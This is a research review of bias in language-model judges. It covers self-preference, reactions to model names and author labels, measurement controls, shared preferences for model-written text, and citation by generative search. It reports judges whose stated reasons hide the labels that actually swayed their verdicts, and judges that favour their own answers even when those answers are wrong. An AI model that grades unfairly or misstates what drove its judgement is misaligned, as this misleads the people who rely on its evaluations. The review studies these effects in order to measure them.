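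A small code-review experiment from 2026 tested the idea more directly. Three open models, Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba, Gemma 4 31B from Google and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, reviewed 63 short pieces of Python code, each in a correct version and a version with one bug. The experimenter kept the code the same and changed a line naming the model that had submitted it. The reviewer chose whether to merge the code at once or test it first, with instructions saying that a test would take three minutes and merging a bug would lose two hours. The experimenter recorded the probability the reviewer gave to merging, averaged over the correct and faulty versions. A higher figure therefore means more trust in the submitter, but it doesn't measure whether the reviewer spotted the bug.

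With English instructions, Qwen was more likely to merge code under every Anthropic name than under any name from its own family. Its average probability of merging code with no name was about 0.13. The name "Claude Opus 4.6" raised this by 0.19, to about 0.32. An invented name raised it by 0.08, so a good part of the increase came from having any name at all.

gpt-oss reacted in nearly the opposite way. Every family of names made it more cautious, and the label "an external assistant" made it the most cautious of all. It was most lenient towards OpenAI names and hardest on Gemma names, which changed 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. Its leniency to OpenAI looks like a preference for its own family, but Qwen's low trust in Qwen names rules out a general rule of that kind.

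The experimenter then compared the reviewers' rankings of the names. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Qwen and Gemma scored 0.15 on the 15 names they both recognised. gpt-oss scored −0.25 with Qwen and −0.14 with Gemma, on seven names each. Each reviewer's own ranking stayed fairly stable when the experimenter split the code samples in half and compared the two halves, so the reviewers seem to have had consistent but different preferences.

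This is limited evidence against the strong version of the idea, in which every model has copied one ranking from the web. With only seven shared names, the data could not rule out moderate agreement between Gemma and gpt-oss. All three reviewers answered without a reasoning step, and none was a closed model. A person checked only 10 of the 63 code samples, and a language model screened the rest.

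According to the experimenter, the reviewers' training data ended at different dates, all before the model names of 2025 and 2026 appeared. The reviewers could therefore have learned only older reputations, and from different stretches of the web. Models with more recent and more similar data might agree more. Qwen cannot have learned the reputation of Claude Opus 4.6 from its training data, so its favorable treatment of that model was probably a response to the familiar word "Claude".

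The results also depended on the language of the instructions. With the same code and the same name line, an invented name made Qwen more willing to merge when the instructions were in English, but slightly less willing when they were in Polish or Chinese. The name Claude Opus 4.6 kept an advantage over no name in all three languages, though a much smaller one outside English. Qwen's lower trust in its own family disappeared in Polish. If these effects come from the names' reputations on the web, the influence of reputation depends heavily on the prompt. Post-training could also have changed how each model reacts to names, and none of these experiments separates its effects from those of pretraining.

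### Whether judges admit it

The reasons judges often give for their verdicts might reveal a name effect, but the available tests use labels for kinds of author, such as "human" or "language model", instead of particular model names. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that both people and language models trusted the same information more when it was labeled as written by a human. The researchers also measured the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. The models gave denser attention to the label than to the content. Attention alone does not prove influence, but the trust scores also changed with the label.

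Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, checked whether judges mention such labels. Six models chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. A sentence about each author followed the texts, for instance that a human had written the first text and a language model the second. The researchers then swapped the labels and counted how often the judges' choices followed them.

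Swapping the author labels on creative stories shifted Gemma 3 27B's rate of choosing the first text by 45 percentage points, in favour of the text labelled as human-written. The shift was 25 points for Qwen3-235B and Claude 3 Haiku and 16 for GPT-4o. On factual questions, GPT-4o's shift was only 6 points. The judges' explanations mentioned the author labels at most 2% of the time for either kind of text.

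A judge that hides nothing would still rarely mention a label that changes few of its verdicts, so the lack of mentions in GPT-4o's reasons on factual questions is weak evidence of concealment. The evidence is stronger for Gemma on stories, because the labels must have decided its choice on at least 45 of the 100 pairs, yet only 1.5% of its reasons mentioned them. The response format may have encouraged this omission, since the judges had to give their choice before their reason, and the written reason therefore could not have contributed to the choice.

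Judges can also mention a label that seems to have had little effect. When the labels described the authors as Black or White, Qwen3-235B mentioned the labels in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but swapping them moved its choices by only 3 points. A judge's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to a label's effect, whether or not they mention it, and swapping the labels is a better test.

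The judges in this study are older models, and Marioriyad and colleagues did not use names such as "Claude" or "GPT". Models do discuss the prestige of those names when asked to guess an author. No one has yet tested whether a current judge would report that a famous name had raised its score.

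## How self-preference is measured and what remains after controls

A judge's self-win rate, which is how often it chooses its own model's text, is a misleading measure of self-preference. If a judge chooses its own answer in 70% of comparisons, its answers may simply be better. The judge may also be lenient towards all model-written text, and would choose another model's text over a human's just as often. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will guess, and so will choose its own bad answers about half the time.

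Panickssery and colleagues defined self-preference relative to how human annotators judged quality. Human annotation is slow and expensive, so later studies have tried other controls, and the amount of self-preference they find depends heavily on which control they use.

### Separating the text, the judge and the self

Suppose several models each describe the same products. The same models then act as judges and choose between a model's description and a human's. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, splits results of this kind with an additive model:

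share = overall mean + generator effect + judge effect + γ (only if judge and generator are the same model)

The share is how often a judge chooses a generator's text over the human text. The generator effect covers whatever makes a text attractive to every judge, and the judge effect covers a judge's general liking for model-written text. The extra share that appears only when a model judges its own text is γ. An invented example with three models shows how this works:

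| Text written by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Model C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Judges A, B and C are equally biased toward their own text, because each chooses it 10 percentage points more often than the other two judges do. A chooses its own text 90% of the time, but B and C also choose A's text 80% of the time. B and C each choose their own text 70% of the time, so self-win rates alone make A seem far more biased than the other two.

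In a complete table like this one, γ is the mean of the diagonal cells minus the mean of the other cells, here 0.767 − 0.667 = 0.10. Every generator and every judge has one cell on the diagonal and two off it, so their effects cancel out. If judge C became more lenient and chose every model's text 10 percentage points more often, it would choose its own text 80% of the time, while the other judges would still choose C's text 60% of the time. Comparing these two rates directly would double C's apparent bias to 0.20, but γ would still be 0.10, because C's leniency raises both means equally.

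Every judge in the example, including B and C, likes A's text best. In the additive model, this appears as a generator effect for A that is 0.20 higher than B's or C's, but the model doesn't identify the cause. A may write better, or the judges may share a taste for A's style. Distinguishing the two requires a gold judgement, which is a verdict from humans, an automatic checker or a trusted panel that serves as the standard. A's advantage would be merit if human readers also preferred its text by 0.20, and shared preference if they chose all three models' texts equally often. In both cases γ would be 0.10.

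A small table also makes it hard to tell γ from chance. Żatuchin tests this by shuffling which judge counts as "self" for each generator and checking how many arrangements give a γ as large as the real one. Five judges allow 120 arrangements, but three allow only six, so even the pattern above could arise by chance one time in six. With five models and 200 trials per cell, the test would detect a true γ of 0.05 about 66% of the time. Using 3,000 trials per cell raises that to 85%, but so does using eight models with 200 trials per cell, because some of the variation between cells doesn't shrink with more trials. When Żatuchin applied the method to three five-model tables published by Laurito and colleagues, the pooled γ was only 0.019, which chance could easily explain.

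### Comparing the judge with a standard

*Beyond the Surface* brings in the standard directly. It takes the win rate that a judge gives its own answers and subtracts the win rate that a gold panel gives the same answers. If δ is the true quality gap between two answers and b is the judge's bias towards its own, the score is the average over all questions of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a gap into a probability of winning. Subtracting the second term removes most of the effect of quality, but the result still depends on how close the contest is. A bias of 0.5 raises the judge's chance of choosing its own answer from 50% to 62% when the answers are equally good. When its own answer is already far better (δ = 3), the same bias raises the chance only from 95% to 97%. Scores for two judges are therefore comparable only if both faced similar gaps.

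The gold panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the tasks were general instructions, German-to-English translation and questions that test truthfulness. In one comparison, the panel gave Qwen2.5-72B's answers a win rate of 54.5% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, so it slightly underrated itself by the panel's standard. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. Without the panel's figure, the difference between Qwen's and Llama's judgements would look like mild favouritism by one or both.

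The panel is an imperfect standard. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, human annotators gave the larger model a win rate of 63% and the panel gave it 66%, but the annotators and the panel agreed on only 74 pairs. Unrelated choices with those win rates would have agreed on about 54. This method can separate a judge's self-preference from the panel's opinion, but because the panel consists of language models, any taste that language models share will still count as quality.

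Tasks with checkable answers avoid that problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, in both orders and with ties allowed. Chen and colleagues reported three ratios:

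- The self-preference ratio is the share of all comparisons in which the judge chose its own answer.
- The legitimate ratio uses only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. It is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the correct one.
- The harmful propensity uses only pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. It is the share of these in which the judge still chose its own.

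On the maths problems, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer in 55.2% of all comparisons. Its legitimate ratio was 97.3%, but its harmful propensity was 86.2%. Across the eleven judges, models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often and were right in a larger share of those choices. Chen and colleagues concluded that strong models favour themselves mostly for good reason.

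Most of those votes went to the correct answer, but that doesn't show that the judges checked the answers carefully. A model that always voted for itself without reading either answer, and whose answer was correct in 95 of 100 such pairs, would have a legitimate ratio of 95% and a harmful propensity of 100%. The same problem affects the paper's finding that better generators are more accurate judges. Every pair included the judge's own answer, so a strong model could achieve high accuracy just by voting for itself.

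The harmful propensity is more informative because it includes only cases where the judge would be wrong to prefer its own answer. But these cases are scarce for strong models, and the average weights all seven opponents equally, regardless of how many cases each supplied. Qwen2.5-72B had a propensity of 100% against five of the seven opponents and about 50% against the other two. The measure also has no obvious baseline. A judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to grade any answer to it reliably, so some votes for its own wrong answer are ordinary grading errors.

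### Subtracting the judge's ordinary mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline for those errors. They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a reference answer, according to the checker or gold panel. The judge compared its own losing answer with the reference, and then compared another model's losing answer with the same reference. For each question, the measure is

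surplus = P(judge chooses its own losing answer) − P(judge chooses another model's losing answer)

Both comparisons involve a question that the judge handled badly, but only one includes the judge's own text. If the judge is merely confused, the two probabilities should be about equal and the surplus should be near zero.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, including the summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues and the two studies above. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1%. It chose other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 34%, leaving a surplus of 20 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B chose its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time but had a surplus of −5.1, so it was slightly more likely to choose another model's wrong answer than its own. (These are voting probabilities, whereas Chen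 and colleagues counted final verdicts, so the raw figures differ.)

This work found that about 90% of measured self-preference disappears and that about half of the earlier results survive. Both figures are correct but measure different things, which has caused confusion.

The 90% figure is the average reduction in a judge's votes for its own losing answers after subtracting the baseline. Roytburg and colleagues calculated this reduction for each combination of judge and dataset. For Qwen2.5-72B on maths, the fall from 54.1 to 20.0 is a 63% reduction. The reported average of 89.6% matches the mean over 50 such combinations, leaving out the four that used news summaries. The starting figures include votes made by guessing, so a judge that guessed on everything would fall from 50% to zero, a 100% reduction, even though guessing isn't self-preference. The average therefore means that nearly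 all of these votes would have gone to any similarly poor answer, not that a careful earlier estimate of self-preference was ten times too large.

The "half" figure refers to the 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset in which the surplus was still significantly above zero. A significant surplus can be tiny. Llama-3.1-8B's surplus on programming tasks was significant at 1 point, while Qwen2.5-7B's 9.4-point surplus on maths, which rested on 29 problems, narrowly missed significance. Even in the 28 significant combinations, subtracting the baseline reduced the votes for losing answers by an average of 75%, so the two headline figures are compatible.

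Only 10.4% of the self-preference exceeds the baseline, as the paper's conclusion correctly states. The abstract puts the two figures in one sentence, which reads as if the surviving results contained 89.6% of the self-preference.

### Which judges still favour themselves

The control also changes which judges look biased. In *Beyond the Surface*, Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers to general instructions against those of Llama-3.1-70B. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points compared with the gold panel, and the 14-billion model by only 2.1. The paper therefore recommends larger models as judges. Roytburg and colleagues reused the same data, and their results for the same opponent run the other way:

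| Qwen2.5 judge | Votes for its own losing answers (%) | Surplus over other models' losing answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8 | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was apparently guessing. It voted for its own answers half the time, which greatly overrated them because they usually lost, but it voted for other models' losing answers just as often. The larger judges made fewer mistakes overall, but more of their mistakes favoured their own text. On MMLU, the surplus also rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model.

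The two studies don't contradict each other, because *Beyond the Surface* measures the net effect over all pairs. In the notation of Roytburg and colleagues, that effect is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × votes for own losing answers − accuracy × missed votes for own winning answers

where accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge's own answer deserved to win. A larger model has fewer losing answers to overrate, and whenever it fails to choose one of its winning answers, its net bias falls. Its effect on a leaderboard can therefore be small even if it is unfair in the cases where its answer is worse. For a developer who uses the judge to find a model's mistakes, those cases matter most.

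Substituting another model's answer works only if the two losing answers are similar. Two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question may choose different options, and a judge that chose B may prefer any answer of B, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the tests on maths, MMLU and programming using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Qwen2.5-72B's average surplus fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, as this explanation predicts, but Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. The researchers consider the results consistent overall. The results support a surplus for some large judges, but its size for any one judge is unreliable.

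Another weakness of the test is that it records only whether a summary lost to the reference, not by how much. GPT-4's surplus of about −23 points on XSUM news articles is therefore weak evidence that it underrates its own summaries. The substitutes came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4, and their losing summaries could still have been better than GPT-4's.

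Both groups also tested whether judges do better when they write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced Qwen2.5-14B's harmful propensity on maths from 59.5% to 27.0%. In the rerun by Roytburg and colleagues, the same model's surplus was −2.8 points without reasoning and 18.4 with it. These surpluses were measured on 28 and 122 problems respectively, so they don't prove that reasoning makes the bias worse. But a judge can make fewer mistakes without becoming less biased in those that remain, and only a measure with a baseline can detect this.

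### Pairs of equal quality

Another option is to use only pairs of equally good answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which was among the 20, scored each answer out of 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

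Yang and colleagues then measured how often each judge chose its own answer in such pairs. They subtracted a baseline, built from equal pairs that didn't include the judge's own answer, to allow for position bias and general style preferences. The result can be negative, because a judge may be biased against its own text.

A judge that chose at random would look perfectly fair on this measure, so each judge first had to pick the better answer in at least 80 of 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Some of the judges that easily told good answers from bad still strongly favoured their own. Across the 20 models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference, and in some cases they showed more. This agrees with the surplus results for large Qwen judges, although the two studies used very different controls.

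The definition of "equal" is the weak point. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. That is good agreement, since Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen close cases, but the experts and the labels still disagreed on about one pair in five.

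These errors may bias the measurement. Suppose a strong model's answers usually score 9 and a weak model's usually score 7, but on one question both score 8. The strong model's answer was probably a little better than its score, and the weak model's a little worse, so a strong judge that chose its own answer in this pair could be right. The baseline can't correct for this, because it contains none of the judge's own answers. Some of the self-preference that Yang and colleagues found in capable judges may therefore be a correct preference for better answers.

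### Comparing judges with one another

When there is no standard for quality, researchers can still compare how a judge rates its own text with how other judges rate the same text. Two recent studies did this with current models and got opposite results.

Chae and colleagues first ran their story-element task without labels. Each model made 30 selections of 20 elements from a list of 200, and every judge scored all 300 selections three times. Because the elements were ready-made sentences, a judge couldn't favour its own wording. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, five times the rate expected by chance.

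Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Across all ten, the gap ranged from 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B. Chae and colleagues then fitted a statistical model much like Żatuchin's, with separate terms for the judge's severity, the quality of the selecting model and the individual selection. With all ten judges included, the remaining bonus for a judge's own selections was 0.181 points. It fell to 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On each criterion, these two judges had given at least 81% of their ratings to two adjacent scores.

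Judges like these can appear to prefer themselves without favouring anyone. Suppose a judge gives everything about 5.5, and other judges rate its selections a point below average. The statistical model predicts that the judge will give its own selections about 4.5, so when it gives them 5.5, the extra point looks like self-preference. The guessing judge in the Qwen results has the same problem, but with votes instead of scores.

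Dropping judges can itself produce a convenient result, so Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten judges with a model that let the bonus vary by judge. The average bonus was again not significant, but individual bonuses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark them down, with these effects cancelling out in the average.

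In their medical study, Ansari and colleagues found a clear bias in all eight judges, which were two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The main test used 620 doctors' questions, with the answers unlabelled and in a random order. The measure is

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

First place is rank 1, so a positive value indicates self-preference. The average was 1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). An answer that moves up 1.22 places beats 1.22 more of its seven rivals, which adds about 17 percentage points to its win rate. Averaged over all the judges, this measure equals γ expressed in ranks instead of shares.

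Using ranks removes the effect of leniency, because even a generous judge can put only one answer first. Ansari and colleagues also corrected for position bias. Guessing can't explain the result either. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer in the middle on average, so it would seem to overrate a weak answer but underrate a strong one. Every judge overrated its own answers, including the models whose answers the other judges ranked highest. The bias persisted when the judges ranked the answers without a list of criteria.

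The effect was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the judges ranked whole consultations with a simulated patient. It didn't clearly change with conversation length.

The main difference between the two studies may be that the medical answers were in each model's own words, while Chae and colleagues had removed the wording from their task. A preference for their own style would explain why judges showed bias in the first study but not in the second. But medical answers also differ in what they recommend and which sources they cite. A model that favours including a certain warning will probably include it in its own answer and reward it when judging. That would raise the rank bias even if style had no effect.

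If a model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do, the answer isn't necessarily worse than the other judges ranked it. All three measures in the medical study compare language models only with one another, so a judge that disagrees with the other seven could in principle be the one doctors would agree with. All eight judges are unlikely to be right in this way, because their answers can't all deserve a higher place. Doctors would have to rank the same answers to establish how much of the 1.22-position difference would mislead a hospital choosing a model.

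## The preference that different judges share for the same generators

The medical study compared language models only with one another, so it could not detect a preference that all eight judges shared. Detecting one requires a standard from outside the group, and the best-known study of the question used human choices.

### Choosing between a person's text and a model's

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B then described the same items. For a product, each model received the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For a paper it received the full text without the abstract, and for a film only the title and year.

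The same five models then acted as buyers. Each saw a description written by a human and one written by a model, in both orders and without the authors' names. It had to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy, rather than judge which description was better written.

Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the item with the model-written description:

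| Item | Writer | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 |

The models favoured model-written text more than people did in every row of the table but the last. For products, GPT-4's text did 23 points better than GPT-3.5's with the models, but only 7 points better with people. The gaps were 18 and 12 points for papers, and 14 and 1 for films. People therefore saw some of GPT-4's advantage too, and the rest is consistent with a shared preference among the models for GPT-4's text. With six assistants per item type, the smaller differences could be chance, and Laurito and colleagues call their human test preliminary.

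### Whether people are the right standard

In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) argued that the models may have responded to stylistic patterns rather than to who wrote the text. Human descriptions, especially amateur ones, may also be less polished, so some of the preference may reflect real quality. If developers train models to imitate effective communication, a model's preference for it may not be prejudice.

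Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put a lot of effort into abstracts. Because model prose might be more effective, they had defined the bias as how much more strongly models prefer it than humans do. They accepted that the models may be reacting to style, through a "halo effect" in which attractive prose raises a buyer's opinion of the product. They consider this a mistake because the style of a description is not evidence that the product is better.

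The reply is persuasive for products, but human choice is only one standard, and people may undervalue good prose. An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), said the models might be "superhuman" shoppers, though it considered a bias more likely. The assistants weren't neutral either. Both descriptions were of the same product, so a buyer who ignored the prose would choose each about half the time. Measured against 50% instead of the assistants' choices, the models' excess preference for GPT-4's product descriptions falls from 53 points to 39.

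The standard is weaker for papers and films. The 2024 version points out that an abstract is a sample of the paper's writing, so its style may be fair evidence about the paper. The film summaries could differ in content as well as style, because the models wrote them without seeing the human version.

The treatment of ties also affects the gap between humans and models. In the 2024 version, the human assistants chose GPT-3.5's abstract 114 times and the human-written one 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. Laurito and colleagues reported this as 46% for GPT-3.5, which counts the ties in the total, but they left the models' invalid answers out of the models' totals. Without the ties, the assistants chose GPT-3.5's abstract 53% of the time, and the gap to the models' average of 58% shrinks from 12 points to 5. The ties make little difference for products.

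### Testing the same data for an own-model bonus

A general preference for model-written text could hide an additional preference of each model for its own text. Żatuchin rebuilt the three five-by-five tables of generators and judges from the study's public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices. He then applied the additive model to the tables. The bonus γ was 0.013 for products, −0.010 for papers and 0.054 for films. The pooled estimate was 0.019, or about two percentage points (95% interval −0.008 to 0.046).

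To test whether these figures could be due to chance, Żatuchin shuffled which judge counted as "self" for each generator. For products, 29 of the 120 possible pairings gave a γ at least as high as the real one (p = 0.24). For the pooled data, 17 did (p = 0.14). The lowest p-value this test could give was 1/120, or 0.008.

A generator's own model was its keenest judge in only 4 of the 15 cases, where chance alone would give 3.

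The test found no own-model bonus, but it could easily have missed one of 0.02. In Żatuchin's simulations, the pooled data had a 97% chance of revealing a bonus of 0.05 and an 80% chance of revealing one of 0.034. The models' shared preference for GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones is far larger. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Any own-model bonus in these data is probably about a tenth of that gap or less.

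A standard regression on the individual choices would have led to the opposite conclusion, with a pooled own-model effect almost four standard errors above zero. Żatuchin rejects that result because the regression treats the choices as independent, while whole cells of the table vary more than chance in the individual choices can explain. For example, in three runs of the same test, GPT-3.5 as judge chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time and gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers.

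Position bias can distort individual cells even when each pair appears in both orders. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first text 80% of the time and, in the other 20%, chooses the model-written text 90% of the time. Its overall rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, which hides most of the preference. Żatuchin found that leaving out items decided by order changed one cell by 42 percentage points.

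Llama's product descriptions show how this could mislead. Llama chose its own descriptions 63% of the time, about 20 points less often than the other models chose them. But the order of the options decided 72% of Llama's choices, against 26% of the others'. Among the remaining items, Llama chose its own descriptions 83% of the time, 2 points more often than the others did. Excluding the choices decided by order also removed an apparent bonus of 12 points for Mixtral. The records allow this check for only two more sets of texts, GPT-4's abstracts and its film summaries. On average across all four sets, the exclusion barely changed the own-model difference.

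All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also discloses a commercial interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and a preference shared by all models would matter to that business. The counts are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

### A contrasting result from question answering

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, found a stronger tie between models and their own text. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models factual questions with two short passages, one from Wikipedia and one by a language model. They kept only questions for which exactly one passage led to the correct answer, and measured which passage the reading model followed:

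DiffGR = (G − R) / (G + R)

G is the share of answers that match the generated passage, and R is the share that match the retrieved one. When Wikipedia was right, an ideal reader would score −1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.66 with its own passages, so it mostly repeated the wrong answer. The readers also favoured passages by other models, though usually less than they favoured their own.

Żatuchin applied the additive model to the four-by-four table and obtained a γ of 0.148 (p = 0.042). Four models allow only 24 pairings, so this is the lowest p-value possible. DiffGR runs from −1 to 1, so a γ of 0.148 means that the share of answers following the generated passage rises by 7.4 percentage points. The pooled γ of 0.019 for products, papers and films is on a different scale and means a rise of 1.9 points, about a quarter as large.

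Part of the difference may come from the task. When a model writes a passage to answer a question, it includes the answer it has learned. If it later follows that passage, it may do so because the claim matches what it learned, not because it favours the prose. Product descriptions leave less room for this because the models wrote them from facts in the human versions.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by asking the questions without any passages and keeping only the cases where the model's direct answer differed from both passages. The general preference for generated text remained, and GPT-3.5's score with its own passages was 0.68. The own-model bonus also remained for the two models with full published figures, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B. On one set of questions it works out at 0.13 before the filter and about 0.12 after it, and on the other at 0.11 both times. Agreement with the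 model's direct answer therefore explains little of the bonus. However, a model that gives one answer directly and another in a passage does not answer the question consistently, so the passage may still contain an answer it would often give.

Another cause of the general preference was that the generated passages were complete, while the Wikipedia passages were fragments of about 100 words. When the researchers cut longer generated passages to the same length, GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.22. Much of the apparent preference for model-written text was therefore a preference for complete text, which is reasonable.

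### Newer texts and judges

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) also shows judges agreeing with one another more than with people. An ensemble of judges favoured stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, in 98.3% of pairs, while human annotators favoured them in 55.2%. All five judge configurations leaned strongly the same way, so averaging their verdicts would not remove the preference. The ensemble had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, but this evidently did not guarantee agreement on texts by stronger writers. It tended to give higher marks to stories with shorter sentences, especially for engagement, but this correlation does not prove that sentence length caused the preference.

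Judges also share a taste for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared human and model preferences for markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. Four of five judges preferred the markdown version more often than people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points, while GPT-4o's rate was close to the human one. The comparison used only 30 pairs, so the smallest gap is about five pairs. If the pattern holds more widely, a generator that formats heavily would have an advantage with most judges, whoever developed it.

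*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measures how much judges prefer their own family's answers once the preference that judges share is removed. It uses answers by Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models that people had also rated. The analysis subtracts the human rating of each answer from the judge's rating, then subtracts the average deviation from human ratings among judges outside the generator's family. The remaining preference for a judge's own family was between −0.035 and 0.028 standard deviations, and none of the three results differed detectably from chance. This fits Żatuchin's finding, although the paper covers only three generators.

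### What search engines choose to cite

Generative search engines retrieve web pages and have a language model write an answer that cites some of them. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied engines built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They gave each engine five pages per query and measured how much of the answer drew on each page and how early the page appeared. A language model then explained the difference between the most and least visible pages, and further steps merged thousands of these explanations into rules, such as covering a topic comprehensively.

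The rules for different engines overlapped by 79% to 84%. Pages rewritten to suit Gemini also became more visible with GPT and Claude, though each engine's own rules worked best. The rules differed more between subjects than between engines, since Gemini's rules for shopping queries overlapped by only 35% to 40% with its rules for general questions.

These overlaps may be overestimates. The researchers compared rules by the keywords they had assigned to them, so two different rules could count as the same. A language model also wrote the explanations, and it may tend to explain any engine's choices in similar terms. A shared preference for comprehensive pages is not necessarily a bias either, because readers may want them too. Still, the study suggests that one style of writing can do well with models from three developers.

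### Image captions

Judges that read images as well as text prefer their own output. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. They rescaled each judge's scores to the same average and spread, then did the same for the scores each generator received. A positive rescaled score means a judge rated a generator higher than the other judges did. All 12 models had a positive score for their own captions, both with and without human captions as a reference.

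The second rescaling removes any shared preference. If all 12 judges had overrated GPT-4o's captions equally, the final table would not show it. The rescaling also makes the size of a score hard to interpret. With 12 judges, no score can exceed about 3.3. InternVL2.5-8B's score of 3.02 for itself means that almost no other judge rated its captions as highly, but the gap in marks could still be small. One unusual judge can also distort the result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for itself rose from 0.49 to 0.93 when the researchers left out LLaVA-1.5, which had marked Qwen's captions very low.

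Some models from different developers also favoured each other, notably GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. Koyama and colleagues suggest that developers may be training towards similar standards, or that models may be learning from one another's output. They could not tell which, because the developers of closed models do not disclose their training data.

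## How generators' outputs get into training data

A generator's text, or other people's opinions of it, can reach another model by at least five routes. Only some of these routes include the generator's name, and text without the name can teach a model the generator's style but not its reputation. A judge trained on thousands of unsigned Claude answers may come to favour Claude's style without learning anything about the name "Claude". Articles that praise Claude could lead a judge to favour the name even if they contain hardly any of Claude's writing.

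### Five routes

Web crawls, the main source of pretraining text, now collect many pages that language models wrote or edited. These pages usually don't name the model. A shop that has GPT write its product descriptions, for example, has little reason to say so. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) cites an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles that detected AI use in roughly 9% of them and found that disclosure was rare.

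Shared chat logs, such as the ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, are more likely to include the generator's name, because users ask a chatbot who made it and some chatbots mention their developer when they decline a request. Most replies in a log still contain no name. A new model's developer may know that ChatGPT wrote these replies, but the model can learn this only if the training text includes that information.

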